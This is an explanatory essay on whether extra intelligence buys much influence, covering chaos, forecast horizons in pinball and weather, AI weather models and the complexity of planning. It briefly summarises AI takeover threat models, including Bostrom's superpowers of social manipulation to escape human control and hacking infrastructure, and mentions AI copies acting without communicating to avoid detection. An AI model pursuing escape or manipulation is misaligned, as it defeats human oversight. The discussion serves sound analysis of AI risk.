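# Limits on prediction and planning, and how much influence extra intelligence buys

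## What it means for intelligence to have diminishing returns

The returns to intelligence are how much more an agent (a person, company or machine) achieves in the world for each increase in its cognitive ability, other things being equal. Much of the interest in the subject comes from the debate over artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers disagree about how much a system far more intelligent than any human could do, and how much damage it could cause. Some writers argue that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much beyond a certain point. Others reply that an agent can win a conflict, or kill thousands of people, without predicting much.

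In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the situation of every object, and could analyse all this data. For such a mind, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, quote the passage because a version of it still supports high expectations of AI. If the world is as predictable as Laplace suggested, a superintelligence (a mind far beyond the human level in nearly every field) should be able to use that predictability to excel at anything.

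Laplace's intelligence needs exact data, the power to process it, and knowledge of the laws that everything obeys. Sceptics about advanced AI raise an obstacle to each. The first is chaos, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. No instrument measures anything exactly, so detailed predictions of a chaotic system fail after a finite time. The second is the amount of computation required. The number of possible sequences of moves in a game, or of decisions in a business, multiplies with every step ahead, and even a very fast computer can examine only a small fraction of them. The third is that nobody has equations for a society that compare with the equations for planets, and people react to one another and to forecasts about themselves.

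### Intelligence and influence

Whether intelligence has diminishing returns depends partly on how it is defined. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the word for the loose cluster of cognitive abilities that, together with culture and technology, let humans transform the world. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Steering means bringing about the states of the world that an agent is aiming for.

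These definitions are reasonable, but they make it hard to ask how much influence intelligence gives an agent, because they already include some influence. An agent that steers better gets more of what it wants by definition. *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book in Reason, makes this complaint and accuses the two authors of hiding their conclusion in the meaning of a word. That is somewhat unfair, since they say openly how they use the word and don't object to other uses. The complaint is still a good reason to define intelligence and influence separately.

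Sceptics can run into the same problem. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a conference paper, measures intelligence by the ability to predict and plan, and therefore concludes that machines with enormously more computing power would be only slightly more intelligent than people. The diminishing returns in that paper are to computing power and knowledge, and it hardly discusses what greater intelligence would achieve.

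A narrower definition avoids the problem. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) defines intelligence as a general ability to solve problems across different domains, which includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. Under this definition, intelligence is distinct from influence, which is the ability to bring about chosen outcomes, including against opposition. A brilliant prisoner in solitary confinement, for example, has almost no influence.

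The phrase "other things being equal" means that speed and the number of copies are held fixed. Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a future system that runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system could gain influence through speed and numbers even on tasks where being smarter hardly helps.

### Ceilings and headroom in three games

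A task's ceiling is the best performance any agent could reach, however intelligent. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance and that ceiling. The research group AI Impacts, which also published Heninger and Johnson's essay, explains the idea with three games in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023).

Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw in tic-tac-toe. Human play is already as good as it can be, so a superintelligence would also draw. In chess, the best computer has been stronger than the best human since 1997. The room for improvement over human play is therefore at least the gap between the human champion and the strongest program, and perfect play may be better still. In pinball, the ball's motion is chaotic, so neither a person nor a machine can plan the next shot once the ball bounces more than a few times before returning to the flippers.

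More intelligence would help little with tic-tac-toe, because people have already mastered it, or with planning in pinball, because nobody can master predicting the ball's path. When experts fail at a task, we cannot tell from that alone whether the task is like pinball or like chess before computers, when even the best players were far below what was possible.

Pinball also shows that headroom depends on how one describes the task. There is little headroom in forecasting the ball's path, but a good deal more in scoring points. According to AI Impacts, a machine could outplay a person by reacting faster, or by hitting the ball so that it avoids the most chaotic parts of the board.

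### Diminishing returns and zero returns

Returns to intelligence diminish when each equal increase in intelligence adds less than the one before. Let *A*(*I*) be what an agent of intelligence *I* achieves on some task. Returns are positive if the slope *A*′(*I*) is above zero, and they diminish if the slope also falls as *I* rises (*A*″(*I*) < 0). Diminishing returns can occur with or without a ceiling. If *A* = log *I*, every doubling of *I* adds the same amount, so *A* grows without limit. If *A* = 1 − 1/*I*, *A* approaches 1 but never reaches it.

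Suppose that *I* rises a thousandfold, from 10 to 10,000. On the logarithmic curve, the agent gains about ten times what a single doubling of *I* would add, and another thousandfold rise would add the same amount again. On the other curve, the agent's achievement rises from 0.9 to 0.9999, which leaves almost nothing to gain. Returns diminish on both curves, so knowing that they diminish is not enough to tell which curve the world resembles.

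The formulas are illustrations, because intelligence has no agreed unit. The same progress can look steep or flat depending on whether the unit is computing power, test scores or something else. This is one reason to argue about how much room for improvement there is on a specific task, where performance can be measured, before arguing about the shape of a general curve.

### Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence"

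Amodei borrows his version of the idea from economics, where the marginal return to labour, land or capital is what one more unit adds when the other inputs stay fixed. For example, an air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does not help if it has run out of planes. Amodei proposes treating intelligence the same way and asking of any task, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

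In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei lists five factors that can limit progress even when intelligence is plentiful. The outside world moves at its own speed, so cells take time to grow and experiments often have to be done in sequence. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas and too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are inherently too complex to predict. Humans impose constraints, such as laws and habits, and physical laws set absolute limits.

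Chaotic systems are an example of intrinsic complexity. Amodei expects that even an incredibly powerful AI could predict a typical chaotic system only marginally further ahead than today's people and computers can. His example is the three-body problem, the motion of three objects that attract one another by gravity. Small errors grow exponentially in such systems, so an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only a little, and measurement errors may reduce that gain.

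Even so, Amodei does not expect low returns overall. He believes that a small number of discoveries, many of them measuring tools or techniques, drive most progress in biology, and that more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times faster. His reasons include that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck, and that many came later than they could have. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took about 25 more years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. This evidence is suggestive at best, and Amodei calls his own predictions guesses. Some of the delays he describes happened because other scientists withheld their support, and it is less clear that greater intelligence would have prevented those.

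He also expects the shortages to ease over time as AI finds ways around them, for example by designing an experiment in a dish to replace a slow one in animals. For most of the essay, he assumes that the AI respects human constraints. An AI willing to break laws or hurt people would face one fewer obstacle, so his list only partly applies to questions about harm.

### The separate question of making AI smarter

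A related dispute is about the returns to effort spent on making AI more intelligent. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), for example, argues that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, can go only as fast as the difficulty of the relevant tasks allows. That claim is about how hard it is to produce intelligence, not how much somebody can achieve in the world by having it.

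How much it costs to improve AI is a separate question from how much influence the improvement brings. Each further gain in ability might cost ten times as much as the last and still bring a large increase in influence. Gains might also become cheap but achieve very little, if every important task were like playing tic-tac-toe or forecasting the path of a pinball. Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but still thinks that factors other than intelligence will limit its effect on the world. Whether chaos and unpredictable societies cap what an AI could do concerns only the second question.

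### Who expects high returns and who expects low ones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the best-known defender of high returns. Humanity owes its dominant position to its brains, wrote Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay, and human brain power is arguably the main thing that limits how fast civilisation develops. His 2014 book of the same title goes further and lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives them as follows:

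- intelligence amplification, for improving its own mind;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control;
- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure;
- technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport;
- economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for the rest.

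Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. Strategizing is the superpower that depends most directly on foresight, so it is the natural one to question for anyone who thinks foresight has limits.

In a review quoted in the same summary, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts the inference from greater intelligence to greater power. Brain size grew much more before humans appeared than it did in producing humans, but the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. Davis asks what would follow if a supercomputer compared to a person as an elephant does to a mouse. His objection shows that one species' success is weak evidence for a general rule, particularly since that success also depends on knowledge built up over many generations. It does not show that the returns to intelligence are low.

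Yudkowsky and Soares also expect high returns to intelligence. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) reports their view that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many technical fields, but they expect its advantage to shrink as plans reach further into the future. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

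### From limited foresight to limited harm

The argument that unpredictability makes AI less dangerous needs four claims, each resting on the one before:

1. No agent can foresee very much.
2. An AI's advantage over people is therefore small.
3. Its influence is therefore small.
4. The harm it can do is therefore small.

One can accept any of these claims and reject the next. For example, limited foresight can still give a large advantage. No chess program can calculate an ordinary game through to the end, yet programs beat every human player because they only need to see somewhat further or judge positions somewhat better. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* takes this view of AI in general, arguing that the limits to prediction are real but in practice do not much limit what AI could do.

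A small advantage can also bring large influence. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* argues that more intelligent machines would have modest advantages, but concedes that a machine that predicts the stock market five seconds ahead of its rivals can dominate trading. It also estimates that a chess player who finds a better move only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, will win 60 to 70% of games. Such edges add up over many rounds. Leaving draws aside, a player who wins 60% of single games will win a 101-game match about 98% of the time. The paper still calls it unlikely that such machines would outsmart humanity, partly because people could use other machines as tools against them. That may be right, but the limits of prediction don't settle it, because it depends on what the opponents have at their disposal.

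Finally, an agent with little influence can do great harm. Someone who lights dry grass on a windy day may burn down a town, but they cannot choose which houses burn or stop the fire afterwards, so by the definition above they have very little influence over what happens next.

The test for diminishing returns is to name a contest and what counts as winning it, then ask how far the best people are from the best possible result. The limit on how well anyone can forecast that result is a different quantity. The most common mistake is to treat diminishing returns as zero returns. AI Impacts criticizes Barak and Edelman for this, saying their argument suggests that the gap in skill between people and a superintelligence is smaller than one might expect, but does not show that the gap is close to zero.

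## Chaos and the distance prediction can reach

How far ahead anyone can forecast a chaotic system depends on how large the uncertainty is at the start, how fast it grows, and how much error the forecaster can tolerate.

### The horizon formula

Let *δ*₀ be the error in measuring the starting state. In a chaotic system the error after a time *t* is roughly *δ*₀ exp(*λt*), where exp is the exponential function and *λ* is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small uncertainties grow. The forecast stops being useful at the time *T* when the error reaches the largest tolerable value, *Δ*. Setting *δ*₀ exp(*λT*) equal to *Δ* and taking logarithms gives

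*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*δ*₀)

If *Δ* is the typical error of a simple baseline, such as the historical average, then *T* is the prediction horizon. Beyond it, a forecast is no more accurate than the baseline.

Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends a forecast surprisingly little. If errors double every three days, measuring the starting state ten times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten days, and a further tenfold improvement adds another ten. Adding 100 days would take measurements ten billion times more precise. By contrast, the error of a clock that gains one second a day grows at a steady rate. The clock is a minute wrong after 60 days, and a clock ten times more accurate takes 600 days to be a minute wrong.

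A more intelligent forecaster can shrink *δ*₀ by designing better instruments, but thinking harder does not change how fast errors grow in the system. Heninger and Johnson therefore describe the returns to reducing the initial uncertainty as logarithmic. They guess that this explains the steady, roughly linear improvement in short-range weather forecasts, since forecasters have used exponentially more computing power on a problem that gets exponentially harder with each extra day of forecast.

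### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) works through the calculation for a simplified game. Three round disks of radius *R* stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with a gap of at least *L* between any two. The ball moves at constant speed and changes direction only when it hits a disk. The player tries to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

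Two possible paths for the ball start out parallel, a tiny distance *d* apart. They meet the first disk at slightly different points, where its curved surface faces in slightly different directions. These directions differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*, and by more if the ball strikes off-centre. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle it arrived, so the angle between the outgoing paths is twice that difference, or at least 2*d*/*R*. The ball then travels at least *L* to the next disk, by which time the paths are at least (2*L*/*R*) × *d* apart.

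With disks of radius 2 cm standing 5 cm apart, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so the uncertainty grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If the player knows the ball's starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, twelve bounces multiply the uncertainty by at least 5¹², or about 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path hits the centre of the next disk, another path 2.4 cm away misses it.

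The horizon formula gives the number of bounces for other starting precisions, if the player can tolerate an error of 2 cm:

| Initial uncertainty | Most bounces anyone could predict |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.001 millimetres | 6.2 |
| An atom's width (10⁻¹⁰ metres) | 11.9 |
| 10,000 times smaller than an atom | 17.6 |

Measuring 10,000 times more precisely buys only about 5.7 more bounces, whatever the starting point.

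Heninger concludes that no intelligence, however great, could predict more than 12 bounces. He argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a velocity, rules out any precision finer than an atom's width. The principle is less strict for an object as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, it would allow a precision of very roughly 10⁻¹⁷ metres, although the jostling atoms in the ball and the disks would blur the path long before that. So 12 bounces is not a strict physical limit, but even a precision ten million times finer than an atom's width would add only ten more.

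### Lorenz and the two-week limit

The weather is harder to predict than pinball in one respect, because the atmosphere contains motions of many sizes that affect one another. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a model of chaos with only three equations. Its prediction horizon follows the formula above, so a forecaster can predict as far ahead as they like if the initial error is small enough. In 1969 he proposed that fluids with many scales of motion become unpredictable after a finite time "which cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error".

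Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, uses an idealised example to explain why finer models can't extend weather forecasts indefinitely. Errors in forecasting a low-pressure system double about every three days. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Suppose a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and can forecast low-pressure systems seven days ahead. Halving the size of the boxes lets it represent smaller motions, but if errors in those motions grow twice as fast, this adds only 3.5 days to the forecast. The next halving adds 1.75. The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which never exceeds 14 days however small the boxes become. Lorenz's atmosphere has this ceiling, whereas in pinball the range of prediction keeps growing with the logarithm of the precision.

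Nobody has proved that the equations of fluid motion behave like this, and Palmer connects the question to a major unsolved problem in mathematics. The main objection to Lorenz's model, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that he emphasised a flow whose distribution of energy across large and small motions fits neither theory nor observation at the scale of weather systems.

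Lorenz (1975), in *Climatic Predictability*, gave a rougher argument for a similar conclusion. Errors in the smallest motions reach their full size within a fraction of a day. After a day or so, they cause errors at larger scales of about one degree in temperature and one metre per second in wind. Those errors then double every three days, as if they had been there from the start. Even with perfect measurements of the large-scale weather, forecasts would therefore have what he called an "absolute limit of a few weeks".

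The usual two-week limit on weather forecasts is a rough estimate. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* calls it a hypothesis and traces it to a 1960s computer model in which errors doubled every five days, a rate from which researchers extrapolated the limit. Later estimates, which Vonich and Hakim (2025) review in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, are mostly a little longer. One study found that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In experiments with more detailed models, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

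These figures are averages. Some states of the atmosphere are much more predictable than others, and forecasters can often tell which by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points and watching how quickly the forecasts diverge.

### What AI weather models show about the limit

Traditional forecasting programs solve the equations of physics. In the past few years, developers have instead trained neural networks on about 40 years of reconstructed weather records, and the best of these now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures.

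Vonich and Hakim used Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast to test the two-week limit. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each with the weather that followed. They then worked backwards through the model to find which small changes to the starting conditions would have reduced the error, and repeated this many times. The final changes were about as large as the ordinary errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, but they cut the error at ten days by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the forecasts, Vonich and Hakim optimised the starting conditions over 32 days. Useful skill then lasted 27.5 days, and some skill remained at 33 days. These longer forecasts required numbers with twice as many binary digits, because the adjustments became finer and finer.

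The experiment needed the future weather to find the right starting conditions, so it can't be used for forecasting, and nobody yet has a way to find them in advance. Part of the improvement also probably came from the adjustments cancelling out GraphCast's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting conditions to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

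Their follow-up study, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), makes this more likely. Vonich and Hakim first made small adjustments to GraphCast itself and left the starting conditions unchanged. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting conditions. Next they adjusted both, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The changes to the starting conditions then reduced GraphCast's error by only 31% on their own. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less certain that the 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit, because they cannot separate real correction from overfitting to one particular stretch of weather.

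Another reason for caution is that AI weather models lack the butterfly effect in the sense that matters for Lorenz's limit. They are chaotic, but tiny errors at small scales do not grow rapidly and spread as they do in physics-based models. Palmer describes a test by the meteorologists Tobias Selz and George Craig, who made the initial errors a thousand times smaller. The errors grew very quickly in the physics-based models but not in Pangu-Weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four newer AI models that generate a range of possible forecasts. Errors did spread to larger scales over time, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth at small scales. The study used a single starting date in June 2021, so it is limited evidence about how the models behave in general.

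One explanation, from Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, is that weather records leave out the smallest and fastest motions, so a model trained on them represents a smoother atmosphere in which errors grow more slowly. They tested this on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, had a Lyapunov exponent (the rate at which small errors grow) about one-eighth of the true system's. It also forecast the slow variables roughly seven times more accurately than a network trained on all the variables.

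Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. The version that moves forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that moves one hour at a time behaves more like real physics, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret than the first, because the one-hour version has to run 24 times as often and so has more chances to add its own errors.

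A model without the butterfly effect is poorly suited to measuring a limit that the butterfly effect is supposed to set. But Vonich and Hakim defend their first study by pointing out that its forecasts matched records of the real weather, which would be surprising if small-scale errors always ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks. Durran and Gingrich (2014) had already suggested that large-scale errors, rather than errors spreading up from the smallest motions, may often limit regional forecasts. If they are right, better measurements of the large scales could help more than Lorenz's argument implies. Two weeks is still a reasonable estimate, but the true ceiling might be closer to a month. None of this work suggests that anyone could forecast the weather on a particular day next year.

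### What stays predictable

In many chaotic systems, averages and the frequency of each kind of event can be predicted much further ahead than the system's exact path. For example, nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January.

Lorenz distinguished two kinds of question about such averages. The first is how they will change over time, for example whether next winter will be colder than normal. Slow parts of the system can help answer this. Sea surface temperature, for example, influences the weather but changes more slowly. Lorenz thought it conceivable that annual averages could be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages twenty years ahead but not a hundred. The second kind of question is how the averages would differ under changed conditions, such as twice as much carbon dioxide in the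 air. Answering it doesn't require predicting the order of events.

A chaotic system's statistics can become unpredictable too. Heninger and Johnson describe systems whose statistics shift unpredictably over time, and systems with several regimes, each with its own statistics, where the starting state determines which regime the system settles into. Lorenz also considered systems that stay in one regime for a long time and then switch without any obvious slow cause. He mentioned a conjecture that the Earth's climate alternates in this way between ice ages and warmer periods. In such a system, a forecaster who assumes that the present regime will continue can do very well for centuries and then be badly wrong when the regime changes.

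### From chaos to low returns to intelligence

Heninger and Johnson argue that if we can prove a system is chaotic, we can conclude that intelligence has diminishing returns there. They add that intelligence becomes "much less useful" without better predictions to plan with.

The conclusion about diminishing returns holds for forecasts of a system's exact path, but whether those returns are also low depends on how close people already are to the horizon. Suppose a careful person can place a pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre, and so predict about three bounces. A machine that could place it to within an atom's width would predict almost twelve. Its returns to precision diminish steeply, yet it predicts nearly four times as far. Weather may leave less room for improvement. If useful forecasts now reach about ten days and the limit is fourteen, even a perfect forecaster could predict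 only 40% further ahead. Both systems are chaotic, so knowing that a system is chaotic does not tell us how much forecasts of it can improve.

The formula also measures the returns to precision, but intelligence can improve more than precision. A clever forecaster may find a different description of the system in which errors grow more slowly. AI weather models seem to benefit from something like this, since they capture the average effect of small motions without tracking each one.

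Earlier researchers overestimated how much data weather forecasting needs because they assumed a particular method. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recount that these researchers expected forecasting from past records alone to require an enormous amount of data, 10³⁰ years of it by one estimate. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a past state that closely matched the present one. It may well have been right for that method, but neural networks work differently and need only about 40 years of data.

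Finally, a longer forecast can be very useful or almost useless, depending on the task. One more day's warning of a storm might decide a naval battle but make no difference to a farmer choosing next year's crops. Some tasks hardly need a forecast, and Heninger himself observes that professional pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the table.

### The reply that the argument proves too much

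Critics of the argument from chaos often reply that it would also rule out things humans have already done, such as eradicating smallpox and landing on the Moon. In its simplest form, the argument is that a superintelligence could not achieve much because chaos is common, planning requires prediction, and no agent can predict chaotic systems for long, but this reasoning applies equally to humans.

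Chaos would stop a machine where it did not stop people only if people have already found most of the regularities in the world and what remains is mainly chaotic. That is very hard to show. An argument for it would have to allow for the further progress we expect from human science, and also rule out every way an AI could avoid or alter the chaotic systems between it and its goal.

This reply works against the claim that chaos makes superintelligence impossible or useless, which Heninger and Johnson do not make. They accept that many tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement. A defender of their argument can say that human achievements came from the predictable parts of the world, and that the limits on prediction in the chaotic parts are the same for everyone. The defender can add that a superintelligence might notice statistical patterns that people have missed, but it cannot predict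 the exact path of a pinball after 30 bounces, because no possible measurement of the starting position contains that information. Some of these limits may matter for AI risk. For instance, Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable.

The defender's answer is a good one, but it replaces a general argument about intelligence with separate claims about particular systems. Each claim needs evidence that the system is chaotic, that people already predict it nearly as well as anyone can, and that the AI's plan depends on something nobody can predict. Meteorologists had studied the atmosphere intensively for decades, so the success of AI weather models is some evidence that people had not found nearly all the useful regularities. So far, though, these models have mostly produced more accurate forecasts with less computing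 within the first two weeks, which is what the defender would expect.

Whether chaos limits an AI in a given contest depends on exactly what its plan needs to predict, how fast errors in that quantity grow, and how much further ahead any forecast could reach than today's best. The most common mistake is to treat the limit on predicting a system's exact path, such as twelve bounces or two weeks, as a limit on everything an agent could know about the system or do with it.

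## When the best plan costs too much to compute

An agent with perfect knowledge of its situation may still be unable to find the best plan. In chess, both players can see every piece, and the rules fix exactly what each move does. Yet nobody knows whether White can force a win from the starting position, because working it out would take far more computing power than anyone has.

### How fast the cost grows

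If each side in a game has about *b* legal moves per turn, there are about *b*ᵈ possible sequences of *d* half-moves, where a half-move is one move by one side. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking two half-moves ahead means examining about 1,225 sequences. Looking four ahead means examining about 1.5 million, and looking ten ahead means examining nearly 3 quadrillion.

Multiplying the computing power by *k* therefore adds only ln *k* / ln *b* half-moves to the search. A thousandfold increase adds 6.91/3.56, or about 1.9. A chess program can search deeper by pruning, which means skipping sequences that cannot change its decision. For example, once it has found one reply that refutes a move, it need not examine the others. If the program always happens to look at the best moves first, pruning cuts the number of sequences to roughly its square root, which doubles the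 depth it can reach.

| Increase in computing power | Extra half-moves, exhaustive search | Extra half-moves, ideal pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 1 million times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 1 billion times | 5.8 | 11.7 |

A game can have a huge number of possible sequences of moves and still be easy to play well. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel points out that nim, in which players take turns removing objects from heaps, can have more possible moves than chess, yet it has a very easy winning strategy that uses a little arithmetic instead of a search. A game's difficulty depends on whether such a shortcut exists, and complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies this.

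Complexity theorists ask how the cost of solving a problem grows with its size, *n*. If the cost grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*², they say the problem has a polynomial-time solution and count it as tractable. If the cost grows like 2ⁿ, each extra item doubles the work. For 100 items, *n*² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Three classes of hard problem come up repeatedly:

- A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one is slow. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a fast method for it would solve all of them quickly.
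- A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest of these.
- EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest that a computer can solve in exponential time.

Mathematicians have proved that EXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution. Most believe the same of PSPACE-complete problems, and of NP-hard ones such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, but no one has proved it.

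### What the theorems cover

*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) studies a very simple model of planning, named after an early planning program. The world is a list of conditions, each true or false. Each action requires certain conditions to hold, then makes certain conditions true or false. The planner knows everything, and nothing happens by chance. Yet deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has only two preconditions and two effects. This is partly because plans can be extremely long. With 30 conditions, the world has about a billion possible states, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them.

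That result covers a whole family of problems, some of which are easy. A polynomial-time method exists if each action changes only one condition and never requires a condition to be false. Bylander's example is a slightly modified puzzle about stacking blocks. An agent can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This may waste moves, and finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, but an agent that just wants the blocks stacked can use a longer one.

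Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that chess on an *n* × *n* board is EXPTIME-complete. The number of pieces grows with the board, and the task is to decide who wins from an arbitrary position, as Demaine and Hearn explain in their survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*. Ordinary chess is finite, as David Eppstein notes in *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles*, so the theorem does not apply to it. Checkers on an *n* × *n* board is also EXPTIME-complete, yet in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues computed that perfect play on the ordinary 8 × 8 board leads to a draw.

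Planning becomes harder still when several agents must carry out a plan together and each sees only part of the situation. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied a team that shares a goal, with each member acting on its own observations for a limited number of steps. With two or more agents, the problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It provably cannot be solved in polynomial time, and any method will most likely take doubly exponential time (growing like 2 to the power 2ⁿ) in the worst case. The problem is PSPACE-complete for a single agent with partial information and tractable for one that sees everything.

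Copies of an AI that share everything they observe can plan as one agent and avoid the extra computation. They lose this option if they must act without communicating, perhaps to escape detection.

It can also be hard to compute how agents with different goals will behave. Economists predict people's behavior using Nash equilibria, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with three players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find one for those that are PPAD-complete.

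Daskalakis and colleagues conclude that if your laptop can't find an equilibrium, "then, probably, neither can the market." If they are right, an AI that cannot compute the equilibrium may lose little, because the people it is trying to predict have probably not reached it either. Equilibria can be computed efficiently for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but only if someone can first write out a table of the payoff for every pair of strategies. For chess, that table would be impossibly large.

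### Why machines win games they cannot solve

These theorems concern exact answers and worst cases, but to win at chess, a program only has to choose better moves than its opponent in the positions that arise. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) distinguished a "Type A" program, which examines every sequence of moves, from a "Type B" program, which examines only some. Today's best programs search selectively and use a neural network to judge the positions they reach.

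Many hard problems have good approximate solutions. In the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen gives the example of finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Programs have found the exact answer for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had found a route through 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Removing the last fraction of a percent can take an enormous amount of computing, but it would make little difference to a delivery company.

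These problems are also hard for the human opponent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, observes that robots trying to defeat humanity would need only better rules of thumb than ours, not a fast way to solve every NP problem. Complexity classes also don't reflect differences in speed. As a problem gets larger, two computers running the same exponential method slow down by the same factor, even if one is a million times faster.

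The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a serious case for the opposite view in two essays that Branwen discusses. Naam writes that chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard because the computing required rises so steeply with their size. Even the fastest and least accurate methods need about four times the computing for a system twice as large. Naam suspects that designing minds is similar. Suppose the difficulty rises with the square of the intelligence of the mind to be designed. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70% as intelligent as itself.

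Branwen replies that the AI could copy itself and isn't limited to a fixed amount of computing. That exchange is about how hard it is to make AI smarter, but the chemistry example is also relevant to what a smart AI could do. Naam also mentions protein folding, some versions of which are exponentially hard. Yet AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, learned to predict the structures of many natural proteins accurately without simulating how they fold. Natural proteins evolved to fold reliably, so their structures are much easier to predict than the worst case.

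Naam's argument works better where ordinary cases are hard and approximate solutions are useless, as in encryption. Designers choose problems whose typical cases are hard, and an almost correct key decrypts nothing, so greater intelligence may be of little help in attacking a sound cipher directly. But an attacker can also read messages without solving the hard problem. Branwen points to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which describe how the US National Security Agency steals keys, plants bugs in hardware and exploits faulty software.

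### Measured returns to computing in games

Researchers can measure how much extra computing improves play in board games, usually by expressing playing strength in Elo points. A player rated *D* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect their own sides of a board. The networks used the AlphaZero method to learn by playing against themselves, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, or about 150 per doubling. A player with twice as much computation as its opponent won roughly two-thirds of the games.

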